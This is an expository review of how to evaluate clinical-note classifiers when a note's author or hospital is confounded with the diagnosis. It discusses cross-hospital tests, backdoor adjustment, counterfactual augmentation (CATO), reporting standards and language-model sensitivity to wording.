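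Koh and colleagues found similar results for reviewers who had appeared in training, so the low figure for unfamiliar reviewers is apparently due to some people's reviews being harder to classify. A hospital that holds out authors should therefore also set aside some notes by authors it trains on, and compare accuracy on the two groups.

The 10th percentile of accuracy across authors also falls when there are few test notes per author. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is 72% for every author. Chance alone would put the 10th percentile at about 60% with 20 test notes per author, and at about 66% with 100. The 10th percentile is therefore hard to interpret unless each author has many test notes.

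To test a classifier on an unfamiliar author in a hospital, researchers need to hold out all notes about her patients, including those that others wrote. If they hold out only Dr. Beth's own notes, her phrases will still be in the training set wherever Dr. Cole has copied them. The classifier may also have been trained on the history of a patient both doctors wrote about.

Accuracy per author can also hide a model's reliance on the author. In the 90/10 example, a model that predicts from the author alone is equally accurate for both doctors but misses all of B's ill patients. Measuring recall for each author would reveal this.

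Testing a classifier on notes by authors excluded from training is a good test for a hospital that expects new staff, but a poor one for a hospital that expects its current doctors to see different patients. As the table shows, both classifiers score 84.4% on unfamiliar authors, but only one would fail if doctors A and B exchanged patients.

### Notes from another hospital

In *Generalizing machine learning models from clinical free text*, Pandian, Vandervest and colleagues (2025) used records of 1,607,393 procedures from 44 American institutions. Each record had a short description of the procedure, such as "Left total knee replacement", and one of 48 anaesthesia billing codes. The researchers trained a neural network on each institution's descriptions and tested it there and at the other 43. Average accuracy was 92.5% at the institution used for training and 71.9% at the others. They report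 the loss as 22.4%, which is consistent with a relative decline, since the averages differ by 20.6 percentage points.

The group tried to narrow the gap by cleaning the text. The lightest version removed punctuation and common words. The next added a medical spelling corrector, and in the most thorough version, two physicians also corrected or expanded 4,902 misspellings and abbreviations by hand. The average share of one institution's words that also occurred at another rose from 46.3% with the lightest cleaning to 52.4% with the most thorough. But accuracy at other institutions rose only from 71.9% to 72.2%, so spelling and abbreviations were probably not the main cause of the gap.

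Pooling data from many institutions helped much more. Networks trained on 43 institutions and tested on the remaining one had an average accuracy of 84.6%. A network trained on 80% of the records from all 44 averaged 87.7% on the other 20%, but that doesn't measure accuracy at an unfamiliar institution. (The paper reports the same gain over single-institution networks, 17.1%, for both, although the averages imply gains of 12.7 and 15.8 points.) Neither kind of pooled network matched the 92.5% that single-institution networks reached on records from their own institution. The pooled networks also had far more training records, which may explain some of their advantage over single-institution networks.

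The loss in accuracy would probably be larger in ordinary use. Pandian and colleagues left out about 1.5 million procedures because their codes did not occur at every one of the 44 institutions. A network can't assign a code that was absent from its training data.

Unlike most hospital tests, this study used every institution as both a training site and a test site, so differences in how hard the institutions' records are to classify largely cancel out in the averages. These differences don't cancel out when a classifier is trained at one hospital and tested at another. Suppose a classifier is right 92% of the time at the hospital where it was trained and 72% of the time at a new one. If a classifier trained on the new hospital's own notes is right only 78% of the time there, changing hospitals accounts for 6 points of the 20-point drop, and the other 14 reflect harder notes.

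Koh and colleagues recommend comparing models on the same test data from a new source, with and without examples from that source in training. This comparison mattered in their work on New York police stops, where models predicted whether a pedestrian suspected of carrying a weapon had one. Performance differed widely between racial groups and between locations, but training models specifically on the groups or places with the worst results did not improve those results. They suggest that the records for these groups were noisier, possibly because of biased policing.

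Even a fair comparison between hospitals doesn't explain why accuracy fell. Pandian and colleagues looked for explanations with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one distribution P differs from another, Q:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

Differences in how often institutions used each billing code accounted for 33% of the variation in performance between pairs of institutions. Differences in the words used for the same code accounted for 23%, and a measure combining the two accounted for 41%. Overlap in vocabulary accounted for 16%. At one institution with poor transfer, 93.1% of procedures were on children, compared with 11.8% overall. A classifier that ignored every writer's habits could still fail there because the procedures are different.

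The result of a test at a single outside hospital also depends on which hospital is chosen. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022), in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*, trained models to predict death in intensive care from age, vital signs and laboratory results. They used ten hospitals and kept the number of training records the same for each. Moving a model to another hospital changed its AUC by a median of −0.018, but the middle half of the changes ranged from −0.065 to +0.032, so more than a quarter of the moves improved the AUC. Models trained at the hospital with the most records lost a median of 0.087. When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four regions and tested across regions, the median change shrank to −0.001. These models did not use notes, but the problem with relying on one outside hospital applies equally to models that do.

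### A controlled change in the link between source and label

Pooling notes from several hospitals gives a classifier more varied writing, but if the label is more common at some hospitals than others, the classifier can use signs of where a note came from to predict the label. This is called confounding by provenance. Ding and colleagues designed a test that isolates this problem by changing how common the label is in each source while holding everything else as steady as possible.

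The notes were 2,528 notes on patients with chronic pain at the University of Washington (UW) Medical Center and 1,877 discharge notes from MIMIC-III. The classifier used only the social history section of each note to predict whether that section recorded current or past drug abuse. The label was positive for 41.1% of the UW notes and 19.8% of the MIMIC notes. The creators of the collection deliberately sought out notes with risk factors, so these rates probably reflect that selection and not how common drug abuse was at either place.

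The group measured the link between source and label by the ratio

$$\alpha=\frac{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{MIMIC})}{P(\text{positive}\mid\text{UW})}$$

In each training set of 2,000 notes, 50% of the UW notes and 20% of the MIMIC notes were positive, so α was 0.4. The test sets of 500 notes had other values of α, but the same overall share of positive notes and the same share of notes from each source as the training sets.

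Suppose each test set has 250 notes from each source, and 175 of the 500 notes (35%) are positive. With α = 0.4, 125 of the positive notes come from UW and 50 from MIMIC. With α = 2.5, those counts are swapped. The number of notes from each source and the total number of positive notes stay the same, so a difference in performance can't come from a change in either.

Fixing the number of positive notes matters because the group measured performance by the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Random guessing gives an AUPRC about equal to the share of positive notes, so its score would change between test sets if that share did.

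The group varied α from 0 to 10 and MIMIC's share of the notes from 10% to 90%, which gave 1,287 usable settings, and ran each one five times. They compared ordinary logistic regression with backdoor adjustment, which averages a note's score over its possible sources. They also compared two representations of the text, a list of the words it contains and a vector from Sentence-BERT, a network that represents whole sentences.

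Backdoor adjustment raised the AUPRC when a larger share of the positive notes came from MIMIC in the test sets than in the training sets. The gain was 0.02 to 0.04 with word lists and reached 0.04 to 0.06 with Sentence-BERT at the largest shifts. When more of the positive notes came from UW, adjustment lowered the AUPRC by 0.01 to 0.02.

That small loss is expected. UW notes were already more likely to be positive in training, and an α below 0.4 makes them even more so. Recognising a UW note then predicts drug abuse even better, so a classifier that relies less on this clue loses some performance. A hospital can't know in advance which way the link between a note's source and the diagnosis will shift, but in this experiment the possible gain was larger than the possible loss.

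Ding, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Robustness of Foundation Model Representations under Provenance-related Distribution Shifts*, turned the results of such tests into a single robustness score. They plotted AUPRC against the logarithm of α, so that doubling and halving α count equally, and fitted a straight line. The closer its slope is to zero, the less performance depends on the link between source and label. They also added vectors from Llama 2, a family of language models released in 2023, in three sizes. This time α was 0.33 in training, with 800 training notes and 200 test notes. The table gives the slopes before and after backdoor adjustment, for three overall shares of positive notes:

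| Text representation | 20% positive | 48% positive | 72% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word list | −0.016 → 0.009 | −0.024 → −0.001 | −0.016 → 0.002 |
| Sentence-BERT | −0.035 → −0.005 | −0.044 → −0.012 | −0.028 → −0.007 |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | −0.012 → 0.007 | −0.024 → 0.001 | −0.013 → 0.005 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | −0.012 → 0.006 | −0.022 → 0.003 | −0.015 → 0.002 |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | −0.018 → −0.002 | −0.027 → −0.003 | −0.012 → 0.003 |

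Adjustment brought every slope closer to zero. Before adjustment, Llama 2 was more robust than Sentence-BERT but barely more robust than a list of words, and the largest version was no more robust than the smallest. The researchers used the models only to produce vectors and trained a logistic regression on those vectors, so the slopes don't show how a fully retrained language model would behave.

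Even a small slope can matter because α can change a lot. With a slope of −0.044, raising α from 1/3 to 3 lowers the AUPRC by about 0.04 if the logarithm is base 10 and by about 0.10 if it is natural.

The slope should also be reported with the level of performance, because a classifier that guesses at random has a slope of zero too. When Ding and colleagues repeated the experiment on hate speech from two online collections, the adjusted word lists had the flattest slopes but a lower AUPRC than the language models' vectors. A straight line can also miss a drop in performance entirely, because the fitted slope would be zero if performance peaked at the α used in training and fell equally on both sides.

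The controlled design gives good evidence that a classifier relies on the source, because the numbers of positive notes and of notes from each source stay the same as the link between source and diagnosis changes. But the test notes come from the same two sources as the training notes, so the design doesn't measure how well the classifier would work at a third hospital. The two sources also differed in their patients and types of note, which probably makes them easier to tell apart than two doctors on one ward. Researchers could build the same test for individual caregivers, but only for those with enough notes about patients both with and without the condition.

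### Simulated data

In a simulation, researchers know how accurate the best possible classifier would be and what every other author would have written. With real notes, nobody knows the highest possible accuracy, so a result of 85% could mean that the method has failed or that the notes don't contain enough evidence to do better. Researchers can also simulate as many examples of rare combinations as they want.

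A method that works in a simulation may fail on real data. Koh and colleagues tried IRM, which had worked on simulated data and coloured digits, on nine of their realistic datasets, and its average result was worse than that of ordinary training on eight of them. Its F1 score for identifying animals in photographs from new cameras was 15.1%, compared with 31.0% for ordinary training. It did better only at detecting toxic comments, and they attribute that gain to sampling comments from smaller groups more often during training. They also cite a method that made classifiers more robust on a standard image dataset but consistently less robust on satellite images.

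A compromise is to add an artificial trace of the author to real notes. Researchers could append the heart specialist's closing line to 90% of the notes on ill patients and 10% of those on well patients, train a classifier, and reverse the percentages in the test set. The medical text would be real, and the researchers would know exactly which clue the classifier should ignore. But a method that can remove a fixed phrase may still fail when the clue is what a doctor leaves out.

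### Several authors, one patient

The most direct test of caregiver invariance is to have several people write about the same patient and see whether the prediction changes. The corpus in which ten clinicians summarised the same 30 charts would allow such a test. If a classifier flags k of the K notes about a patient, the share of pairs of authors with different predictions is

$$\frac{2k(K-k)}{K(K-1)}$$

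If the model flags nine of a patient's ten notes, its predictions differ for 20% of the pairs of notes. If it flags five, they differ for 56%. The average of this percentage over all patients is the probability that replacing one randomly chosen author with another would change the prediction.

Researchers would have to report accuracy as well, because a classifier that gives everybody the same answer never changes its prediction. They would also need to measure how often the prediction changes when the same clinician summarises a chart twice, some weeks apart. The clinician will probably choose different words the second time, which may change the prediction. Only changes beyond that baseline rate would be due to differences between authors. The ten clinicians wrote one summary per chart, so their corpus can't supply this baseline.

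Thirty patients are also too few for firm conclusions. Even if none of their predictions changed, the true share of patients whose prediction would change could be nearly 10%, at 95% confidence. For a condition that affects one patient in ten, the corpus would contain about three cases.

When a prediction changes between summaries, someone needs to read them to determine whether missing evidence or style caused the change. For example, it is reasonable for a hypertension classifier to score two summaries differently if only one mentions hypertension. The clinicians also wrote from finished charts, so they all had the same facts. On a ward, two doctors may ask different questions and examine the patient differently, and this test would miss that part of the author's influence.

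A language model could write extra versions of each note much more cheaply than clinicians could. But if the same model also wrote the counterfactual notes used in training, the test notes would contain the same mistakes as the training notes. A classifier that had learned from the training notes to treat a terse style as a sign of hypertension might pass this test, but testing it on notes written by clinicians would reveal the error.

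### Choosing settings on the test set

Every method in the earlier comparisons has settings to choose, such as the strength of a penalty or when to stop training. If researchers try several settings and keep the one that does best on the out-of-distribution test set, the method's score on that set no longer measures how well it would do somewhere new.

When the setting with the highest test accuracy is chosen, that accuracy tends to be an overestimate, partly because of luck. Suppose 20 settings all have a true accuracy of 70%, and the test set has 500 notes. Each measured accuracy is typically off by about 2 points. If the 20 errors were independent, the highest measured accuracy would be 73.8% on average, almost 4 points above the true accuracy. Measurement errors on a shared test set are usually correlated, which makes the overestimate smaller but doesn't remove it.

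A larger test set would reduce this kind of luck, but it would still contain information about how author and condition are linked at the new hospital. If researchers choose the strength of a penalty using notes where the usual pairing is reversed, they will pick the strength that suits a reversal. A hospital could not make that choice without labelled notes from its future rota. This information can help more than the method itself, as it did in the comparison on intensive care data by Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues.

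Choosing settings on a random part of the training hospital's notes avoids this problem, but it favours classifiers that rely on who wrote the note. In the example at the start, it would select the classifier with 92.2% over the one with 84.4%.

Koh and colleagues choose settings on shifted data that is separate from both the training and the test data. For their satellite images, they train on years before 2013, choose settings on 2013 to 2015, and test on 2016 and later. The equivalent for hospitals is to train on some, choose settings on another, and keep a third untouched until the end. In their experiments, choosing settings on shifted data led to test results as good as or better than choosing them on data like the training set. They note that an earlier study by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found the opposite on datasets with fewer and more varied sources, so the best choice may depend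 on how closely the hospital used for choosing settings resembles the test hospital.

Researchers don't always keep these stages separate. Pandian and colleagues chose the size of their network partly by how well it performed when trained at one institution and tested at another. Their results at outside institutions may therefore be slightly too high, though one choice of network size is unlikely to have raised them much across 1,892 pairs of institutions.

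### What researchers should report

Readers can judge such a test only if the paper explains how the researchers used each part of the data. Several of the 27 main items in the TRIPOD+AI checklist of Collins and colleagues cover this. Authors should describe how they divided the data and every step of building the model, including how they chose its settings. They should also give the number of participants and of cases used for training, for choosing settings and for the final test. A reader could then tell whether the data used to choose settings were separate from the data used in the final test.

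Authors should also identify any differences between the training and test data in care setting, rules for including patients, outcome and predictors. When they test an existing model, they should compare the distributions of important predictors in the two datasets. They should report results with confidence intervals and give separate figures for key subgroups. If they examined how much performance varies between clusters such as hospitals or countries, they should report that too.

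The checklist doesn't list note writers as a kind of cluster, so a study could follow it and still report only a single average across all writers. Under another item, researchers should describe the qualifications and demographic characteristics of anyone whose subjective judgement was needed to measure a predictor. A clinical note depends heavily on its writer's judgement, so a strict reading of this item would require some account of who wrote the notes.

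Collins and colleagues stress that the checklist is not a tool for judging quality. A paper that uses a random split can still meet every item. For a classifier that reads notes, the most useful additions would be the number of authors in each dataset, how many of them appear in both training and test, and the recall for each author with enough cases. Reporting the number of notes for each combination of author and condition would also let readers check whether the rare combinations had enough notes to test.

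## What have tests on hospital notes shown?

Feder and colleagues tested CATO on three tasks that used hospital notes. In each, they trained PubMedBERT on MIMIC-III notes, then tested it on other MIMIC-III notes and on notes from elsewhere. CATO outperformed the other methods on the outside notes in all three tasks. This is fairly good evidence that it helps a classifier work on another institution's notes, but much weaker evidence that it does so by making the classifier ignore who wrote a note.

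### How the tests worked

The main results come from CATO A, the version that adjusts vectors instead of rewriting text. To build the counterfactual notes, the researchers chose caregivers who had written about several patients, and matched patients on medications and laboratory results. Their description of the matching doesn't mention vital signs, although their overview of the data lists them. Vital signs would include the blood pressure readings that a careless rewrite gets wrong. The researchers trained the classifiers on the real and counterfactual notes together, and averaged each score over five training runs.

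The group compared CATO A with ordinary training, reweighting, reweighting plus the MMD penalty, IRM, group DRO and naive augmentation, in which a language model writes extra examples without any matching. For restaurant reviews, they also tested conditional augmentation, in which a language model rewrites one text in the style of a matched one. They don't report results for conditional augmentation on hospital notes, so the hospital results can't show how much of CATO A's benefit comes from matching patients and how much from borrowing the change between two notes.

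In *Causal-structure Driven Augmentations for Text OOD Generalization*, the preprint of the same paper, Feder, Wald and colleagues (2023) add that they trained their models for up to 20 passes through the notes, stopping earlier if the error on validation notes had not improved for three passes. Limiting training this way helps make the comparison fair, because reweighting and group DRO can fail when a network fits every training note perfectly.

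### Finding conditions in outside notes

The first task was to find medical concepts (problems, tests and treatments) in text. The outside notes came from a 2010 competition on the same task, run by a research initiative called i2b2 (Informatics for Integrating Biology and the Bedside). The researchers trained their programs on part of MIMIC-III, labeled according to the competition's guidelines.

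On the i2b2 notes, CATO A raised precision by more than 7 percentage points and recall by more than 8, compared with ordinary training. F1 appears only as bars on a chart, but precision and recall both rose by at least 7 points, so F1 must also have risen by at least 7. The other methods also improved on ordinary training, and naive augmentation helped least. Feder and colleagues describe CATO A as substantially better than the alternatives but give no figure for its lead in the text. On MIMIC-III itself, only naive augmentation improved the results, and only slightly.

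The researchers don't explain in the main text how they applied CATO A to this task. The method produces one vector for a whole discharge summary, but a program that finds concepts normally has to label individual words. The researchers may have turned the task into yes-or-no questions about whole notes, such as whether a note mentions heart failure. If so, their scores aren't comparable with those of programs that mark the exact words.

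The task also only requires a classifier to identify what a note states, so a good score is little evidence that it can diagnose a disease nobody has written down.

### Recognising sections

In the second task, the classifier had to recognise the sections of a note, such as the history or the medications, from their contents alone. The researchers removed the headings because these vary between hospitals. CATO A again did best on the outside notes, which came from a private collection, but it didn't help on MIMIC-III. Naive augmentation did best on MIMIC-III, but every other method beat it on the outside notes.

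A link between author and label does not easily explain this result. Nearly every discharge summary has a discharge diagnosis section, whoever writes it. Some sections are optional, and surgeons presumably write more about procedures than other doctors do, but for most sections, knowing the author barely helps predict which section a passage belongs to. Because the link is weak, breaking it should bring only a small gain. CATO A may instead have helped because its extra versions of each note showed the classifier more of the ways different authors fill the same section.

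### Finding private details

The third task was to find demographic traits, meaning private information that remains in a note after software has removed names, ages, dates, addresses and similar identifiers. The outside notes came from i2b2's 2006 competition. The preprint gives full figures for this task:

| Training method | F1, MIMIC-III | Precision, outside | Recall, outside | F1, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
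| Ordinary | 79.3% | 53.3% | 90.1% | 66.9% |
| Reweighting | 79.9% | 56.8% | 91.4% | 70.0% |
| Reweighting and MMD penalty | 79.8% | 56.2% | 91.5% | 69.6% |
| Naive augmentation | 80.4% | 52.9% | 89.6% | 66.5% |
| CATO | 79.7% | 59.8% | 90.2% | 71.9% |

CATO improved outside F1 by 5.0 points over ordinary training, but reweighting alone improved it by 3.1. Reweighting needs only the authors and labels, with no matching or counterfactual notes, so a hospital might reasonably choose it for this task. The table doesn't show how much the five runs varied, so CATO's lead of 1.9 points over reweighting could be partly due to chance. The table also doesn't include IRM or group DRO.

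The gain comes entirely from better precision. For every 100 real traits in the outside notes, ordinary training produced about 79 false alarms, compared with about 70 for reweighting and about 61 for CATO. On MIMIC-III, ordinary training produced only about 19 per 100.

However, recall was much higher on the outside notes than on MIMIC-III (with ordinary training, 90.1% compared with 78.1%). Losing a useful clue should make a classifier miss more traits, so the two collections probably differ in some other way. The traits may be rarer in the outside notes, which would lower precision even if the classifier worked just as well, or the people who labelled the two collections may have counted different things as private.

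On the restaurant reviews with a spurious correlation, CATO B reached 75% accuracy, compared with 70% for conditional augmentation, 68% for reweighting and 62% for naive augmentation. Part of CATO B's lead may come from extra training data, because it added more than twice as many reviews as conditional augmentation (926) or naive augmentation (1,000).

### Do the gains come from ignoring the author?

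According to Feder and colleagues, neither i2b2 collection includes the number of people who wrote the notes. The researchers therefore couldn't compare recall between note writers or check whether a prediction would change if someone else had written the note. Their tests measure how well a classifier transfers to another institution's notes, not caregiver invariance.

Lemma 1 also doesn't predict a gain at a new hospital, because it covers the same caregivers seeing different patients. In the earlier example with three medical signs, the author clue became useless on notes by authors with unfamiliar habits, but it didn't make the predictions worse.

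Removing that clue would help CATO A at a new hospital only under certain conditions, such as the new authors sharing habits with the old ones but seeing different patients. For example, terse notes might come mainly from surgeons at one hospital and from emergency doctors at the other. Removing the clue might also help if the network had learned less medicine in training because recognising the author was easier. Both explanations are plausible, and the published tests don't distinguish between them.

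Giving up a useful clue should lower accuracy at the training hospital, as it did in the three-sign example. But on demographic traits, CATO's F1 on MIMIC-III was 0.4 points higher than that of ordinary training, which is a reason to doubt that it gave up a useful clue. Knowing the author probably never helped much in these tasks, since the notes themselves contain the answers. Alternatively, removing the clue may have lowered accuracy somewhat, and more varied training data may have made up for it.

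Reweighting adds no new text, yet it improved F1 on the outside notes in the demographic task. This is the best evidence in these tests that the link between caregiver and label somewhat hurt performance. The evidence would be stronger if reweighting had also lowered the score on MIMIC-III, as removing a useful clue should, but that score rose slightly.

Extra notes can also help for reasons unrelated to authorship. Liu and colleagues improved billing-code predictions by adding rewritten notes to their training data, and those notes didn't imitate any particular caregiver. More text isn't always enough, since the naive augmentation in Feder's experiments did worse on the outside notes than ordinary training did in the demographic task. But CATO A's extra examples differ from the naive ones in several ways besides the author. They are vectors, not new text, and each one combines information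 from two real patients.

A placebo test could separate these explanations. Researchers would randomly shuffle the caregiver identifiers among the notes, rerun CATO A unchanged, and test it on the same outside notes. The shuffled version would still add vectors built from matched patients, but the changes of author would be meaningless. If it did as well as the real version, the gain would have nothing to do with caregivers. Researchers could also test the claim directly, without a second hospital, by scoring held-out MIMIC-III notes that have unusual pairings of caregiver and condition.

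### Does MIMIC-III record who wrote a discharge summary?

CATO A's matching depends on knowing who wrote each discharge summary. MIMIC's documentation does not specify whether summaries have an entry in the caregiver field, and MIT's *Table mimic.mimiciii.noteevents*, which describes the database's structure, shows that the field can be empty.

The caregiver field may often be empty for discharge summaries, because caregiver identifiers come from the bedside charting systems and the summaries do not. Summaries also lack a record of when someone saved them, which a charting system would normally supply. According to MIMIC's documentation, discharge summaries, radiology reports, electrocardiogram readings and echocardiogram reports never have a saving time, while all other notes do. The missing time doesn't prove that the caregiver field is empty too.

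Feder and colleagues report over 3,500 authors and an average of 571 notes per author. At that average, about 3,650 authors would account for every note in the table, so the average looks like the total number of notes divided by the number of authors. It would be too high if many notes have no recorded author, and these figures don't show whether that is the case.

Anyone with access to MIMIC-III can check this by counting the discharge summaries with an entry in the caregiver field. The answer affects the findings as follows:

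- If most summaries have an entry, the matching could work as the paper describes.
- If only some do, the counterfactual notes come from a small and perhaps unusual group of patients. The main text doesn't report how many notes the matching produced.
- If none do, the researchers must have identified the authors in another way, for example from a signature in the text, and the main text describes no such step.

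In the last case, there would be little reason to attribute the higher scores on outside notes to a change of caregiver, though the scores would still be real because they come from real notes with real labels. Anyone repeating the experiment should therefore start with this count.

### Where the outside notes came from

A test on another hospital's notes is more informative the more the hospitals differ, so it matters where the i2b2 collections came from. Feder and colleagues describe the 2010 collection as 826 records from Partners HealthCare, the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center and the US Department of Veterans Affairs. If they are right, none of these notes came from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, which supplied MIMIC-III. Their list still needs checking against the organisers' own account, because the Department of Veterans Affairs helped run the competition and could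 have been mistaken for a source of notes.

If Beth Israel Deaconess, the training hospital, did supply some of the notes, part of the outside test was in-distribution. Some patients might appear in both collections, since MIMIC-III covers 2001 to 2012. Every method's score would then overestimate how well it would do at a new hospital. But the test would probably understate the gain from CATO A, because CATO A did not improve results on notes from the training hospital. If a third of the test notes came from that hospital, an average gain of 7 points would mean a gain of about 10.5 points on the rest.

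According to the same account, the 2010 collection includes progress notes, radiology reports and pathology reports as well as discharge summaries. CATO A produces only counterfactual discharge summaries. The outside test may therefore be difficult partly because it includes unfamiliar types of note, a problem that imitating other authors would not address.

Feder and colleagues may have mistakenly described a later competition in their account of the 2006 collection. They say the task was to identify obesity and related conditions in 694 discharge summaries from Partners HealthCare. But they used the collection to test whether a classifier could find private information, which can't be tested with obesity labels. The article on recognising obesity in their reference list also dates from 2009.

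If the 2006 competition was about private information, the labels suit the task and only the description is wrong. If it was about obesity, someone must have labelled the private details separately, and the score depends on whether they followed the same rules as the people who labelled MIMIC-III. Different rules could explain why, in the table, the classifier finds 90% of the traits but nearly half of what it flags is wrong. The methods could still be compared with each other, since all were scored against the same labels, but a precision of 53% or 60% would be weak evidence of how well any of them protects patients' privacy.

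### A later comparison that uses CATO's name

Cho, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-guided Clinical Text Augmentation via Query-Based Model Collaboration*, compare their own method of rewriting notes with several others, including one they call CATO. Their version of CATO prompts a language model to change only a note's writing style. It doesn't match patients or imitate a particular caregiver, so it resembles CATO B without the step meant to make CATO B reliable.

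In their own method, a small program trained to recognise medical terms first lists those in the note. A language model then rewrites the note with instructions to keep every listed term. Suppose the small program finds a share r of the important terms, and the language model alters a listed term with probability ε and an unlisted one with probability p. The expected share of important terms that the rewrite alters is at most

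$$r\varepsilon+(1-r)p$$

With r = 80%, ε = 10% and p = 50%, this is 18%, compared with 50% without the list. The calculation assumes that the list doesn't cause the language model to make more mistakes with everything else.

The group trained two classifiers on MIMIC-III notes with and without rewritten ones, then tested them on real notes from the same database. The classifiers predicted whether a patient would return within 30 days, whether the patient would die in hospital, and how many days the stay would last. Lower is better in the last column:

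| Classifier and extra notes | Readmission, accuracy | Death, accuracy | Length of stay, typical error in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3, none | 52.6% | 91.1% | 17.8 |
| Qwen-3, plain rewording | 52.0% | 90.7% | 16.4 |
| Qwen-3, style prompt ("CATO") | 55.2% | 91.0% | 18.7 |
| Qwen-3, protected terms | 59.9% | 91.7% | 15.6 |
| BERT, none | 72.1% | 89.7% | 15.4 |
| BERT, plain rewording | 73.6% | 91.6% | 13.6 |
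| BERT, style prompt ("CATO") | 73.0% | 92.3% | 13.5 |
| BERT, protected terms | 75.7% | 92.9% | 13.1 |

With Qwen-3, CATO improved readmission accuracy but harmed the other two predictions, which is how Cho and colleagues summarize its effect. With BERT, the style prompt improved all three. Many of the differences are too small to interpret. For Qwen-3, the standard errors for readmission are about 4 points, larger than the style prompt's gain of 2.6. The clearest effect is on length of stay with BERT, where the standard errors are about 0.1 days or less. The style prompt cut the prediction error by 1.9 days, but plain rewording cut it by 1.8, so asking for a different style added almost nothing.

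The choice of classifier affected accuracy in predicting readmission much more than the extra notes did. BERT without extra notes was 12 points more accurate than Qwen-3 with the best ones.

Cho's group also measured how many medical terms were kept in 300 rewritten notes. The style prompt kept 47% of the original terms and added 62 new ones for every 100 in the original. With protected terms, 79% were kept and 33 were added per 100. When synonyms were counted as the same concept, the shares kept were nearly equal (72% and 73%), so the style prompt often replaced a term with an equivalent one. It still added more concepts that weren't in the original (38 per 100, compared with 26).

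These figures probably overstate how well the group's own method works. The method discards rewrites that lose or add too many terms, and the group measured the results with the same kind of program that picks the terms to protect. When the group measured with a different program, their method still kept more terms than the style prompt (76% compared with 59%) and added fewer.

One of their examples rewrites the invented pneumonia note from Feder's appendix. The version produced with the style prompt kept the patient's hypertension, which GPT-4 had dropped in the original paper. But it changed his fever to a high fever and added "a strong desire to return to his normal activities", which was not in the note.

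In another test, GPT-4o, a language model, assigned billing codes from both the original and the rewritten notes. Its F1 was 18.5% with the originals, 14.7% with the style prompt's versions and 19.2% with the versions that protected medical terms. The style prompt therefore removed information that a reader needs. The rewriting models were small, with 0.6 to 3 billion parameters, and a larger model would probably lose less information.

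These results don't show whether CATO itself works, because Cho's group tested only on notes from the training hospital, where CATO brought little or no improvement in Feder's experiments either. A replication would need matched patients, known authors and notes from another hospital.

Keeping medical terms unchanged would be one way to preserve the evidence for the labels in CATO B's rewritten notes, but the notes would then be less like those of a caregiver who leaves such details out.

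## Do large language models remove the problem?

The classifiers in those tests were trained on labelled hospital notes. A large language model can answer a question about a patient from a prompt, without training on the hospital's notes. It therefore hasn't learned that doctor A sees most of the ill patients, and can't use that link. But its answers may still depend on wording, and they may be more accurate for some clinicians' notes than for others'.

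That is enough to make its performance depend on which doctor sees which patients. Suppose a prompted model finds a condition in 80% of ill patients when doctor A writes the note, but in only 60% when doctor B does, because B's notes are terse. If A sees 90% of the ill patients, recall is 78%. It falls to 70% if the doctors share the ill patients equally, and to 62% if A sees only 10% of them. The recall of a classifier that predicts the condition whenever A wrote the note would fall much further, from 90% to 10%, but the prompted model isn't caregiver-invariant either.

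### Do answers change with the wording?

*The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) changed the wording of 61 messages from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. Four models, including GPT-4 and one specialised in medicine, gave advice on each message. The researchers recorded whether the advice was to manage at home, whether it was to visit a clinic, and whether it was to have a test or referral.

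Language models can give different answers to the same text, so the researchers also reran the original messages and subtracted the changes that appeared anyway. The table gives the remaining increase in changed answers, in percentage points:

| Change to the message | Manage at home | Visit a clinic | Test or referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Hesitant language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
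| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

All of these except the 0.3 were statistically significant. Dramatic language also raised the rate of wrongly advising patients to stay at home by 5.9 points, judged against clinicians' answers. Some of the changes may be reasonable, because a patient who writes "wow" and "really" can sound sicker, but that reason doesn't apply to extra spaces.

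The group also tested 1,333 cases written in a clinician's style, where the models had to name the diagnosis. Typing errors lowered accuracy by 7.0 points, lower case by 7.7 and extra spaces by 8.7. The researchers didn't vary the tone of these cases, because they were studying how patients write. They interpret their results as general brittleness, not as a consistent response to particular changes. The difference matters to caregivers because brittleness causes errors on everybody's notes, while a consistent response to terse writing would harm the patients of terse doctors.

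People may react to wording too. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) asked four models and 36 medical students the same three questions about 800 texts. They measured stability by mutual information, or how much the answer to the original text reveals about the answer to the changed one. Mutual information was higher for the students, so the researchers concluded that models are more sensitive to gender and style.

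This measure is unfairly low for anyone who nearly always gives the same answer. A model that recommends managing at home for 2% of patients and never changes an answer would score only 0.14 bits of mutual information. A student who recommends it for 40% of patients and changes 10% of her answers would score 0.51 bits. The models in the study recommended managing at home for almost nobody, and tests or referrals for almost everybody, so the comparison is weak evidence on those two questions.

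*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same laboratory, avoids this problem by measuring accuracy. It tested five models on 6,232 texts made from 1,954 cases, taking the majority vote of three physicians on the original text as the right answer. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the originals, slightly more often than the physicians (90.5%), but its accuracy fell by 10.1 points when the patient's language became dramatic. Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 15.9 points. MedGemma-27B, a medical model, had the lowest accuracy on the originals, but its accuracy never fell by more than 3.6 points.

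The group then kept only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite, which favors the physicians in any comparison with the models. Averaged over two gender changes and two tone changes, accuracy fell by 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, 3.6 for GPT-4o and 13.0 for Qwen. For the fifth model, DeepSeek-R1-32B, the paper reports an overall loss of 14.2 points, but its figures for the three questions average 10.9. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be more consistent.

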